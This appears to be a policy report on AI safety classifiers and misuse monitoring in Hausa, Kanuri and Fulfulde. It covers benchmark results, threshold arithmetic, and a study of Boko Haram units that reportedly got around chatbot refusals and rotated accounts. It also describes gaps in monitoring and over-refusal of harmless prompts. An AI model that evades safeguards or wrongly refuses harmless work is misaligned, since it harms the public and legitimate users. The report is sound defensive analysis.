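Unlike AfriGuard's scores, these appear to measure only how well a model finds violations. If about half the conversations contain one, as the design implies, a model that flagged everything would score 67. By that standard, the first five models, which learned fixed categories, were almost useless in African languages. PolyGuard's small improvement outside English may only mean that it flags more of the text it cannot interpret.

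DynaGuard and the two safeguard models were trained to apply a policy the developer supplies, and general models such as Llama 3.3 can do so without special training. Eight of the ten models in these two groups did better when the policy was left in English than when it was translated. A Nigerian team could therefore write its rules with local experts and give the classifier an English version. The translations may partly explain the lower scores, so rules written directly in Hausa could do better than translated ones.

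The larger safeguard model did far worse than the smaller one when everything was in an African language. *UbuntuGuard* attributes this to safety training that tied the larger model too closely to English. That can be only part of the reason, because even without the extra training, the larger gpt-oss model scored 64.6 and the smaller one 75.4.

Error rates also varied by language. When everything was translated, the models misclassified 24 per cent of the conversations in Swahili, 32 per cent in Zulu and 44 per cent in Nyanja, a language spoken in Malawi.

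UbuntuGuard shows that some models can apply local rules. It doesn't show how much harm models catch with local rules that they would miss with a general policy, because it didn't test the same models with one.

### Translating into English first

*Translate, then Detect*, by Bell and colleagues, is the main evidence for translating messages into English before classifying them. The researchers, most of them at Meta, compared this approach with classifying the original text in 17 languages. They measured performance with AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

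*Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that in 13 of 16 languages, translation beat classifiers that had not trained on similar data. Those 13 include the four languages with the least text (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), and these four are therefore the most like Hausa. Both methods scored below 0.5 in all four, so translation's wins there are no reason to prefer it.

Amharic, the only African language in the study, had no suitable classifier for that comparison. Translation scored 0.99, against 0.88 for a classifier trained on similar Amharic data. This was the best translated result in any language, even though Amharic had by far the least text and Bell and colleagues otherwise found that translation helped more in languages with plenty of text. The Amharic test should be repeated before developers rely on the result.

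The translation model can also refuse to translate toxic messages, which are the ones the classifier is meant to detect. Llama 3.1 8B refused some of them. Further training on translation removed the refusals in every example that human annotators checked, but it tended to make classification less accurate in low-resource languages.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation errors are especially likely with dialects, text that mixes languages, and complicated word forms. Hausa has all three. Translating text before every decision also adds cost and delay.

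### Training on related languages

CREST is a classifier meant to work in 100 languages after training in 13. To choose the 13, Bansal and Mishra translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. They averaged the encoder's internal states for each language, used the averages to sort the languages into eight groups, and picked one or two high-resource languages from each group, including Swahili. They then translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the chosen languages for training.

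The method assumes that what the encoder learns in one language helps with others in the same group. An experiment with Indian languages supports this. The score on Sindhi was 86.1 after training on Hindi alone and 85.6 after training on Sindhi. Training on Chinese instead of Hindi lowered the average score for six Indian languages from 86.3 to 82.7, so training on a related language helped a little.

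CREST had no Hausa safety examples in training. Across six tests, its larger version averaged 83.9 in Hausa and 86.3 in English. The smaller version averaged 79.1 in Hausa and 83.7 in English.

CREST over-flags more than those averages show. Three of the six tests contain only harmful requests, so flagging everything would earn a perfect score on them. The JailbreakBench test is harder because half of its requests are harmless lookalikes. If Bansal and Mishra used both halves, as the scores suggest, flagging everything would score 66.7. In Hausa, the smaller version of CREST scored 66.4 and the larger one 71.5. Neither seems able to tell a dangerous Hausa request from a harmless one that resembles it. The company has released only the smaller version.

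The non-English tests were machine translations, like the training data. The larger version scored only 56.8 on a test of cultural harms that did not rely on translation.

CREST's main advantage is speed. Bansal and Mishra, who work for a company that sells AI security, report that the larger version runs more than ten times as fast as large classifiers. It has about half a billion parameters and could run on a phone.

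### Small encoders trained on African languages

AfroXLMR-Guard is smaller still, at 270 million parameters, and its training data included Hausa examples. Azime and colleagues took an encoder already adapted to African languages and trained it on AfriGuard's prompts in all ten languages, the English originals of those prompts, and AfriGuard-XL.

AfroXLMR-Guard reportedly performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. This is encouraging, but ShieldGemma 9B, one of the models it was compared with, is weak in these languages. AfroXLMR-Guard also had an advantage because Grok 3 wrote both its training and test prompts, so the style of the test was familiar even though the scenarios were new. Messages from real Hausa speakers, with missing hooked letters and some English mixed in, would be a harder test.

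Outside Africa, classifiers built for one region have done well. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes LionGuard 2, a small classifier for Singapore trained on Singlish and local categories of harm. It beat commercial moderation services across 17 tests, which suggests that local examples can make up for a classifier's small size.

Azime and colleagues also trained a refusal detector, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts whether the answer is a refusal. Researchers can use it to measure refusal rates without paying for a large LLM judge. It scored above 90 per cent F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. The older detector was not trained on African languages and could process only 512 tokens, so it may have cut off long answers.

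The new detector may have learned to judge the prompt instead of the answer, though. In AfriGuard, every harmful prompt comes with a refusal and every harmless prompt with a helpful answer, so a detector could get the right label from the prompt alone. The test would not reveal this because its examples are paired the same way. When Azime and colleagues applied the detector to answers from real models, it labeled more answers in African languages as refusals than the older detector had. They suggest that its ability to read longer answers may explain part of the increase, but some of the extra refusals could be mislabeled harmful answers to harmful prompts. Testing the detector on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers would show whether it makes this mistake.

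### Using a large general model as the classifier

General-purpose models have the best published accuracy in African languages, in both AfriGuard and UbuntuGuard. But Bell and colleagues found that an English classifier working on translated text beat an LLM judge in six of seven low-resource languages. Their judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which writes African languages very badly. General-purpose models evidently have the advantage only when they understand the language.

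An LLM judge can understand a language well and still disagree with human reviewers. In a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, Swahili was one of the three languages in which LLM judges differed most from human reviewers, according to *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026). The exercise tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, so the result may not hold for ordinary prompts.

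Some general models also decline to classify prompts, including harmless ones. Claude Fable 5 returned no verdict for 11 per cent of AfriGuard's harmless prompts in African languages, compared with 3 per cent in English. A product that treated a missing verdict as a sign of harm would block these harmless prompts.

The main drawback of OpenAI's safeguard models, which the company acknowledges, is that they take too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower reasoning model should examine. The slower model sometimes works while the user is already reading the answer, and the company steps in afterwards if the model finds a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends safeguard models for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier. Developers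 working in Hausa are usually in this situation.

If the fast classifier barely works in Hausa, it will not pass harmful messages on to the slower, better model. Sending every Hausa message straight to the slower model would avoid this, and should be affordable while Hausa is a small part of a product's traffic.

None of these four methods has a published result in Kanuri or Fulfulde. Translation is the easiest to try, but UbuntuGuard had to drop Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, because its translations scored close to zero. Either Google Translate or the automatic grader had failed, and the same could happen with Kanuri. CREST depends on an encoder trained on text in the language, and the 63 languages that Bansal and Mishra name include neither Kanuri nor Fulfulde. A small encoder trained on a few thousand checked examples seems more promising in the long run. In the meantime,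 a developer could test a strong general model on a few hundred messages from native speakers.

### Messages that mix languages

Bansal and Mishra tested classifiers on code-switched harmful prompts. DuoGuard, a small multilingual classifier, scored 53.1, Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9, PolyGuard scored 90.6, and the two versions of CREST scored 92.5 and 93.2.

The test measures only how often a classifier misses attacks. It comes from a collection of attacks, so it probably contains few or no harmless prompts, and a classifier that flagged all mixed text would score very well. Flagging all mixed text would be a serious fault in Kano, where such text is normal.

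The classifiers have no published scores on Hausa mixed with English. TukaBench has suitable harmful prompts, which it has so far used to test chatbots. A team could add harmless prompts in the same style and run both sets through the main classifiers.

### An invented example with 100,000 messages

Scores on balanced tests are a poor guide to how a classifier performs in use, because most people ask for nothing harmful. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Classifier A catches 95 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, while Classifier B catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 8 per cent.

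| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful messages missed | 5 | 40 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 999 | 7,992 |
| All flags | 1,094 | 8,052 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 0.7% |

Even with classifier A, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, because it flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless messages, or 999, and 95 per cent of the 100 harmful ones, or 95. With classifier B, a reviewer would read about 134 flagged messages to find one harmful one.

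If A is the classifier for English and B the one for Hausa, a harmful message is eight times as likely to get through in Hausa as in English, and a harmless one is eight times as likely to be flagged. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless messages has an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag with A and an 81 per cent chance with B.

B would still get a respectable weighted F1 score of 75 per cent on a balanced test like AfriGuard. Nearly half of the dedicated classifiers scored 53.1 per cent or lower, so some real classifiers may do worse in Hausa than B does here.

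A's figures are optimistic for English, but not unreasonably so. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller version of HaloGuard, an open classifier, missed 9.5 per cent of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless ones in English tests. After its developers corrected for mislabelled examples, the rates were 3.1 and 3.2 per cent. Ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than test prompts, so the classifier may wrongly flag fewer of them.

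The same arithmetic applies when a fast classifier selects which messages a slower one checks. If B did the selecting, the slower model would check 8,052 messages instead of 100,000 and could clear most of the wrong flags, but it could not catch the 40 harmful messages that B missed. Lowering B's threshold would catch some of them but send more messages to the slower model.

Developers should therefore choose the threshold separately for each language, using labelled messages in that language. With about 500 harmless Hausa messages, roughly the number in AfriGuard's test set, a developer could tell whether a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent or 8 per cent of harmless messages, but not whether it flags 1 per cent or 2 per cent. That smaller difference amounts to about 1,000 blocked messages in every 100,000 harmless ones. Kanuri and Fulfulde have no public set of labelled prompts, so developers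 who switch on a classifier in either language today have to guess the threshold.

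## Monitoring for misuse after release

Monitoring can work with a weaker classifier than blocking can, because a monitoring team has time to look at everything an account has done, while a blocking classifier has to judge each message almost instantly. This ought to help in Hausa, but most of the steps that follow a flag need someone who can read the language.

### From a flag to a closed account

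The invented Classifier B catches 60 per cent of harmful Hausa messages and wrongly flags 8 per cent of harmless ones. It is close to useless for blocking single messages, but it can be fairly good at finding bad accounts if the team counts flags across many messages. Suppose the team opens a case when B has flagged at least 6 of an account's last 20 messages. The team will then open a case 99.8 per cent of the time if all 20 are harmful, and 0.4 per cent of the time if all 20 are harmless.

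That calculation assumes that B's mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. A fraudster who wants the same kind of text message every day will tend to ask for it in the same words, and if B doesn't recognise those words in Hausa, it will miss them every time. Most people who misuse a chatbot also ask it ordinary questions, and if only 4 of the 20 messages are harmful, the chance that the team opens a case falls to about 11 per cent. The team would have to guess how many flags to wait for in Kanuri and Fulfulde, as it already has to guess the classifier's threshold.

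Grouping related accounts can reveal some of the misuse that the flags miss. Accounts may share a payment card, a device or a pattern of activity, whatever language they use. Investigators can also use a model to convert messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and look for accounts with similar ones. This is riskier in a language the model represents poorly. Two unrelated Kanuri messages might have similar embeddings simply because both are in Kanuri, and the software would then wrongly link the accounts that sent them. The Kanuri example is an inference from how models handle other languages with little text.

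Someone then has to read the conversations. If nobody on the team knows Hausa, the team will use machine translation, which tends to soften harmful text, so reviewers are more likely to miss real misuse than to accuse an innocent user. Ambiguous words are also a problem. An investigator looking into an armed group, for example, needs to know whether *daga* in a message means "battle". Unlike a classifier working in real time, reviewers have time to get a second translation or hire a translator.

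A human reviewer who speaks the language can tell a threat from a news report that quotes one, and a request for a scam message from a question about how to recognise one. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, a reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need about 18 hours with Classifier A and 134 with Classifier B. A company with only a few Hausa reviewers would therefore give them far more to read than its English reviewers get for the same number of messages sent.

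The team can then warn the user, close the account or refer the case to the police. A warning is useless if the user cannot read it, and a user whose account the team closes by mistake needs a way to appeal in a language they write. Referral carries the greatest risk. A mistranslated Kanuri sentence could draw the attention of the security forces to a harmless person in a region at war, and an officer who receives only an English summary cannot notice the error.

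A company's own figures may not show that its reviewers lack language skills. If a reviewer closes a case without understanding the conversation, the records may look the same as those for a case where there was no harm. A developer has no such records for an open model that people run on their own computers.

### Spoken questions

Many chatbots accept speech. Some convert it to text first, so the classifier and the reviewer both depend on the transcript. Software that recognises Hausa badly may produce nonsense or similar-sounding English words, and the classifier then scores the faulty transcript. In other chatbots the model processes the audio directly, so the developer has to make a separate transcript or keep the recording for a reviewer to listen to.

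Speech recognition software probably makes more errors in Fulfulde than in English because there is little transcribed Fulfulde speech to train it on. Fluent speakers who never learned to write their language well may also be more likely than English speakers to speak to a chatbot rather than type. If so, Kanuri and Fulfulde speakers will often use voice input, the kind a monitoring team is least able to check.

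### The Cambridge study of Boko Haram

The most detailed account of organised misuse in the region concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in northeast Nigeria. The conflict around it has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. In July 2026, Cambridge University researcher Antonia Juelich published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a study based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the movement's two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine.

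The interviewees said that the factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. HSToday's long summary of the findings, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, describes use before attacks for weapons and planning, during attacks for tactical advice, and afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. Most earlier public evidence was about propaganda.

Former ISWAP members said foreign trainers came to their camps between 2023 and 2025, and that one session was for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. ISWAP and JAS then both set up specialist units to question chatbots. ASIS International puts these units at 5 to 20 people, but a former JAS commander described one of 23, according to *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a Dominican Republic Post reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. They passed their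 questions to a commander or to the unit, which sent back the answers.

The chatbots sometimes refused, but interviewees told Juelich that trained users found ways around the refusals and switched accounts if a company blocked one.

Some of the requests would have been hard for any monitoring team to recognise as misuse. For example, ISWAP fighters asked how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich accepted that such a question isn't necessarily harmful, but said safeguards should have stopped requests about explosives. A classifier should probably let the motorcycle question through in both English and Hausa, and only the rest of the account's history might reveal its purpose.

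### How far the testimony can be trusted

Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), and she spoke to each interviewee about twice on average, which gave her some chance to check their accounts. Members of two warring factions also described similar units and training. The interviewees are unlikely to have invented the whole story.

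The details are less certain. The interviewees were recalling events from months or years earlier, and former fighters may have reasons to exaggerate what the group could do or to play down their own part. People who agree to talk to a researcher may also differ from those who don't. In *The Handler Was the App*, Ingram describes the study as field testimony without server logs or forensic evidence. Ingram, who used to run the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, still takes the findings seriously.

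Not all 27 necessarily knew much about AI. Juelich told Al Jazeera that roughly 10 of them discussed its use, according to Dominican Republic Post. The figure opens a passage about bomb-making and may refer only to that. Either way, some of the most alarming claims are probably based on what about ten people said.

The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and HSToday notes that it doesn't claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The interviewees did describe more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. They may be right, but the fighters were also gaining experience and getting help from abroad during those years, and interviews cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of AI.

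News reports disagree about when the interviews took place. France 24 dates the most recent interviews to mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the interviews in 2025 and 2026. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) gives mid-2025 as the latest date for the group's use of AI, so France 24 may have confused the two dates. Most of the testimony covers 2023 and 2024, and one interviewee could speak about 2025. The companies have replaced the models from that period, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work on the newer ones.

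### The missing detail about language

The most important fact for judging safeguards in African languages is which language the fighters used with the chatbots, but neither HSToday's summary nor the press coverage of the study includes it. The interviewees' remarks about typing questions were published in English, which is not evidence that they typed in English. One former commander mentioned asking questions by voice, but the language is not reported there either.

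The closest thing to evidence is an africa.com article, *Boko Haram's AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat*, which lists translating technical information among Boko Haram's uses of AI. Members may have asked questions in English and had the answers translated into Hausa or Kanuri, but they could just as easily have translated foreign manuals.

Much of the use seems more likely to have been in English or Arabic than in Hausa, though this is a guess. The trainers were foreigners, and Islamic State operates largely in Arabic. Because the specialist units handled the questions, a faction needed only a few members who could write English or Arabic. A fighter could ask a question in Kanuri, and someone in the unit could type it in English and relay the answer in Kanuri, so the chatbot would receive no Kanuri.

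If that is what happened, the case is evidence of misuse in a region where people speak Hausa and Kanuri, but not of a failure specific to either language. Safeguards in English were weak enough to explain it. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism nonprofit, published tests of 27 models on about 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the prompts, and about 80 per cent of those about explosives, according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. Ingram points out that all the prompts were in English.

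The interviews contain some evidence about where monitoring failed. If companies blocked some of the group's accounts, they or an automatic rule detected something. The group could carry on because it had other accounts, so the weak step was probably linking related accounts, which depends on language less than any other step. Hiring Hausa reviewers would not have fixed that by itself, although a reviewer who understood the conversations might have noticed that several accounts belonged to the same people.

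### What the companies replied

Juelich briefed Google and Anthropic before she published. Google disputed the findings, and a spokesman, Karl Ryan, told The New York Times that the company's experts had found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Outsiders cannot check that judgement without seeing what the experts read. It is also hard to reconcile with the former members' accounts of better explosives, unless the better answers came from other companies' chatbots or the members gave AI too much credit.

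OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it designs its systems to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence. When it detects misuse, it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Anthropic said it relies on automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partners. It added that no company could counter these threats alone, which fits Juelich's finding that the group used chatbots from several companies.

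The two companies' replies describe most of the steps from automatic detection to referral. As printed, they omit whether either company had found the accounts before the study and which languages their investigators can read.

### How to read a threat report with no Hausa cases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish threat reports on selected cases of misuse that their investigators have found and stopped. A reader could search the 2025 and 2026 reports for cases in Hausa, Kanuri or Fulfulde. Finding none would be weak evidence that nobody misuses chatbots in those languages, and also weak evidence that the companies cannot detect such misuse.

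Suppose a company has found a large number of cases and picks 30 at random to describe. If 1 in 200 of all the cases were in Hausa, there would be about an 86 per cent chance that none of the 30 was. If 1 in 10 were in Hausa, that chance would be only 4 per cent. The absence of Hausa would therefore be evidence that it did not make up a large share of the cases the company had detected, but it would be compatible with a small share. In practice, companies do not select cases at random. They presumably prefer cases that are new or politically important, and they may hold back any that the police are still investigating.

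A report also includes only cases that passed every earlier step of the monitoring process. A company that cannot recognise misuse in Kanuri would publish the same report as one whose Kanuri users did nothing wrong. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know how many Kanuri conversations each company checked and whether a Kanuri speaker read them.

A misuse case with conversations in Hausa would show that the monitoring chain had worked in Hausa at least once, though not how often it fails. A case known only to come from Nigeria would be weaker evidence, because the user may have written in English.

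### Hausa on TikTok

Social media companies have faced a similar problem for longer, and outsiders can see their failures more easily. In April 2025 Bulama Bukarti, a security analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, said on Nigerian television that Boko Haram members were openly running TikTok accounts, some of them verified, and hosting live sessions in Hausa (AfriPost, *Boko Haram uses TikTok, deploys drones for surveillance*, 2025). GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also describes Hausa live streams in which Boko Haram members showed off stolen military equipment.

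The case is good evidence that Hausa propaganda streams got past TikTok's moderation, but only suggestive evidence that TikTok had too few moderators who understood Hausa. Such a shortage may well be the explanation, though neither account gives the number of moderators or how long the streams stayed up. Live video is hard to moderate in any language, and TikTok may have had Hausa moderators who never saw the streams because its software had not flagged them.

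Dialects and coded language make monitoring harder even in languages with far more text. Aliyu Dahiru, who covers extremism for the Nigerian news organisation HumAngle, told Acts Social that ISWAP's supporters do much of their online communication in Arabic dialects, which makes automated moderation less effective. The supporters also use emojis and other coded expressions that take long observation to understand. Dahiru was talking about Arabic, but Kanuri and Fulfulde also have strong dialect differences, and a reviewer who knows only one dialect might miss a lot.

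TikTok's problem became public because a Hausa speaker watched the streams, which were open to anyone. Chatbot conversations are private, so other users cannot report them, and the company depends on its own flags unless someone outside supplies a lead.

Such leads exist. Dominican Republic Post reports that researchers from Tech Against Terrorism got into a pro-Islamic State technical forum where supporters discussed how to use AI. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the evidence, and proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share it. A tip that identified an account would let a company investigate without waiting for a classifier to recognise harm in Hausa, but the company would still need someone who could read the conversations.

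## What equal protection would require from AI developers

A company that promised Hausa speakers the same protection as English speakers could mean that its safeguards miss harmful requests equally often in both languages, that they block harmless requests equally often, or that the same amount of harm remains after every safeguard has run. If the company's classifier is weaker in Hausa, no choice of settings can match the English rates for both missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones.

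### Three meanings of equal protection

Equal missed harm means that the same share of harmful messages gets past the safeguards in each language. Equal over-refusal means that people with harmless questions run the same risk of a refusal or a block. Equal remaining risk means that the expected damage is the same after all the safeguards are applied.

Classifier A, from the earlier invented example, missed 5 per cent of harmful English messages and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose it can match that 5 per cent in Hausa only by wrongly flagging more than 1 per cent of harmless messages. No threshold would then match both English rates, because raising it to reduce wrong flags would miss more harmful messages, and lowering it would wrongly flag more harmless ones.

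A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Assume that the scores of harmless messages form a bell curve centred on 0, and that those of harmful messages form one centred on d, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a threshold t:

missed harm = Φ(t − d)

over-refusal = 1 − Φ(t)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Classifier A's error rates in English give a d of about 3.97. Classifier B, which represents Hausa, missed 40 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of harmless ones, so its d is only about 1.66. The table shows what happens when the developer moves B's threshold.

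| Setting | Missed harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| English, Classifier A | 5% | 1% |
| Hausa, original threshold | 40% | 8% |
| Hausa, threshold set to match English missed harm | 5% | 49% |
| Hausa, threshold set to match English over-refusal | 75% | 1% |

The developer must block half of all harmless Hausa messages, miss three quarters of the harmful ones, or accept something in between. Avoiding this trade-off requires a classifier that better distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones, which takes data and money to build.

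A developer could also equalize error rates across languages by making the English classifier worse, which would help nobody. It is better, then, to define the duty as a maximum for each error rate, with the same maximum applying in every language.

Remaining risk depends on more than the classifier:

remaining risk = harmful requests × share that gets past every safeguard × share of those answers that are usable × damage per usable answer

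Suppose people send 100 harmful requests in English and 100 in Kanuri. In English, 5 get past the safeguards and 80 per cent of the answers are usable, which gives 4 usable answers. In Kanuri, 60 get past but only 5 per cent of the answers are usable, which gives 3. Kanuri has the lower remaining risk even though its safeguards are far worse. If a later model wrote Kanuri as well as English and nobody improved the safeguards, the number of usable answers in Kanuri would rise from 3 to 48.

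Remaining risk is the closest of these measures to what people care about, but nobody can observe the number of harmful requests or the damage from each. This measure is probably most useful for deciding which languages to work on first. Testers can measure missed harm and over-refusal, so developers should base their promises on those.

### What developers report

Developers usually publish a system card or model card, a document on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, includes two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU, among its capability results. In the card, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model's output quality varies by language.

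For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and "language facilitators" to build tests of reading and reasoning in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. In one set of OpenAI's results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 in English and 26.1 in Hausa, while the newer GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 and 58.5. The gap between the two languages shrank from 54 points to 35.

The next table compares the languages used to test capability with the languages listed for refusals or classifiers. A dash means the table lists no languages for that purpose, though the developer may still have tested some.

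| Model | Capability | Refusals or classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Two multilingual tests | – |
| GPT-4o | Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba | – |
| ShieldGemma | – | English |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | – | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai |

The entries for Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard show only the languages the companies list for these classifiers. This is weaker evidence than a published score for each language.

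Overall safety results cannot show whether a model has become less safe in a particular language. Anthropic reports in its summary that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Both findings could be true even if the models' performance in Hausa got worse. If 1 per cent of the test prompts are in Hausa, and the failure rate in Hausa rises from 10 to 60 per cent while the rate in all other languages falls by one percentage point, the overall rate still falls by about half a point.

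The industry's own guidance advises against this kind of average. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, recommends separate results by language, type of harm and, where it matters, dialect or script. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that a developer can tell whether the trained refusal or the classifier failed. The guidance covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks, but both recommendations make as much sense for fraud.

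This is advice, and the related political promises are not much firmer. According to Frontier Model Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need to develop tests for under-represented languages, which falls well short of promising a score. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the legal regimes it follows, both written outside Africa. A rule on language coverage from Nigeria or the African Union would have to specify languages, tests and maximum error rates, because a regulator could not check compliance with a general duty to be safe in every language.

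### Joint tests by governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, has tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated all or some of about 700 English prompts into the nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and native speakers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

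On average, they accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of English. But in Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories, and at least one gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Kenya's institute analysed the Kiswahili answers and found that some gave part of the harmful instructions before saying the activity was illegal. Both models are now old, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores.

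*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that tested two AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. The agents received 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved.

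The agents passed far less often than the chat models, at about 46 per cent for one and 23 per cent for the other. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only one of the agents did better in English. The pass rate combines two of the meanings of equal protection, because an agent failed if it did something harmful or refused a harmless task. Two languages could therefore have the same pass rate even if the agents did more harm in one and refused more harmless tasks in the other.

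LLM judges also did worse in the agent exercise. In the chat exercise, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six languages, not including Kiswahili. In the agent exercise, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 per cent across judges and languages, and was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Judging an agent is harder because the judge has to follow every step the agent took. But part of the increase may come from a better review procedure. Japan's institute noted that reviewers in the chat exercise could see the judge's verdicts, which may have pulled them towards agreement. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

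### The GSMA and Zindi challenge

The African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge relied on volunteers instead of institutes. GSMA and Zindi announced it at a trade fair in Barcelona on 4 March 2026, according to tech.africa's *GSMA and Zindi launch AI safety challenge to stress-test language models for Africa* (2026). Participants tried to make models built for African languages and settings misbehave, and labelled the kind of harm they produced. The aim was to find failures before they reached people who use such models in banking, healthcare and government services, according to Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026).

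*Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026), a post on the competition site, describes how Zindi reduced the 320 participants' attempts to the 4,216 tests in the benchmark. Software removed invalid entries and near-copies. Two LLM judges, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, scored the rest, and Claude Sonnet settled disagreements. An attempt then had to produce the same bad behaviour repeatedly. Muddled answers did not count, which avoids the common mistake of treating gibberish as a safety failure.

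The choice of judges is a weakness. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 could barely write Hausa in the HausaSafeLM experiment. Zindi may have used a larger version, but the post lists no check by native speakers. The benchmark also contains only attempts that worked, so it can't be used to measure how often the original models failed. It is better suited to checking whether a new model repeats known failures.

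Tech.africa says the benchmark covers eight languages, but meganomaly counts 18 African languages. The eight are the largest and, by GSMA's figures, make up 95 per cent of the tests. Hausa accounts for 21.6 per cent, or about 910 tests, which makes this one of the larger collections of Hausa safety material. Neither Kanuri nor Fulfulde is among the eight. The other ten languages share about 210 tests, so if either is included, it probably has a couple of dozen at most.

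### Candidate duties and their costs

Publishing results by language requires the least work of these duties if a developer already runs the tests. The main work is collecting enough prompts. If a classifier misses none of 60 harmful prompts, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of similar ones. To claim fewer than 1 per cent, the developer needs about 300 prompts without a miss. The same numbers of harmless prompts would support the same claims about over-refusal.

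Publishing the results would show attackers which language to try, which is a more serious objection. But attackers can already find the weak languages by translating a few requests, and academics already publish such results. A developer could fix the worst failures before publishing, or give exact figures to a government institute and publish only whether each language met the ceiling. Keeping everything secret mostly disadvantages Hausa-speaking customers who are trying to choose a product.

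Native speakers should write some of the prompts and grade a sample of the answers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that they also carry out the adversarial testing, and that developers check an LLM judge separately in each language before relying on it. For fraud or hate speech, a careful speaker with some training is enough. For biological weapons, the grader must be fluent in Hausa, for example, and have expertise in biology, and export controls may restrict who can see the prompts. It seems sensible to start with everyday harms, where suitable people are easier to find.

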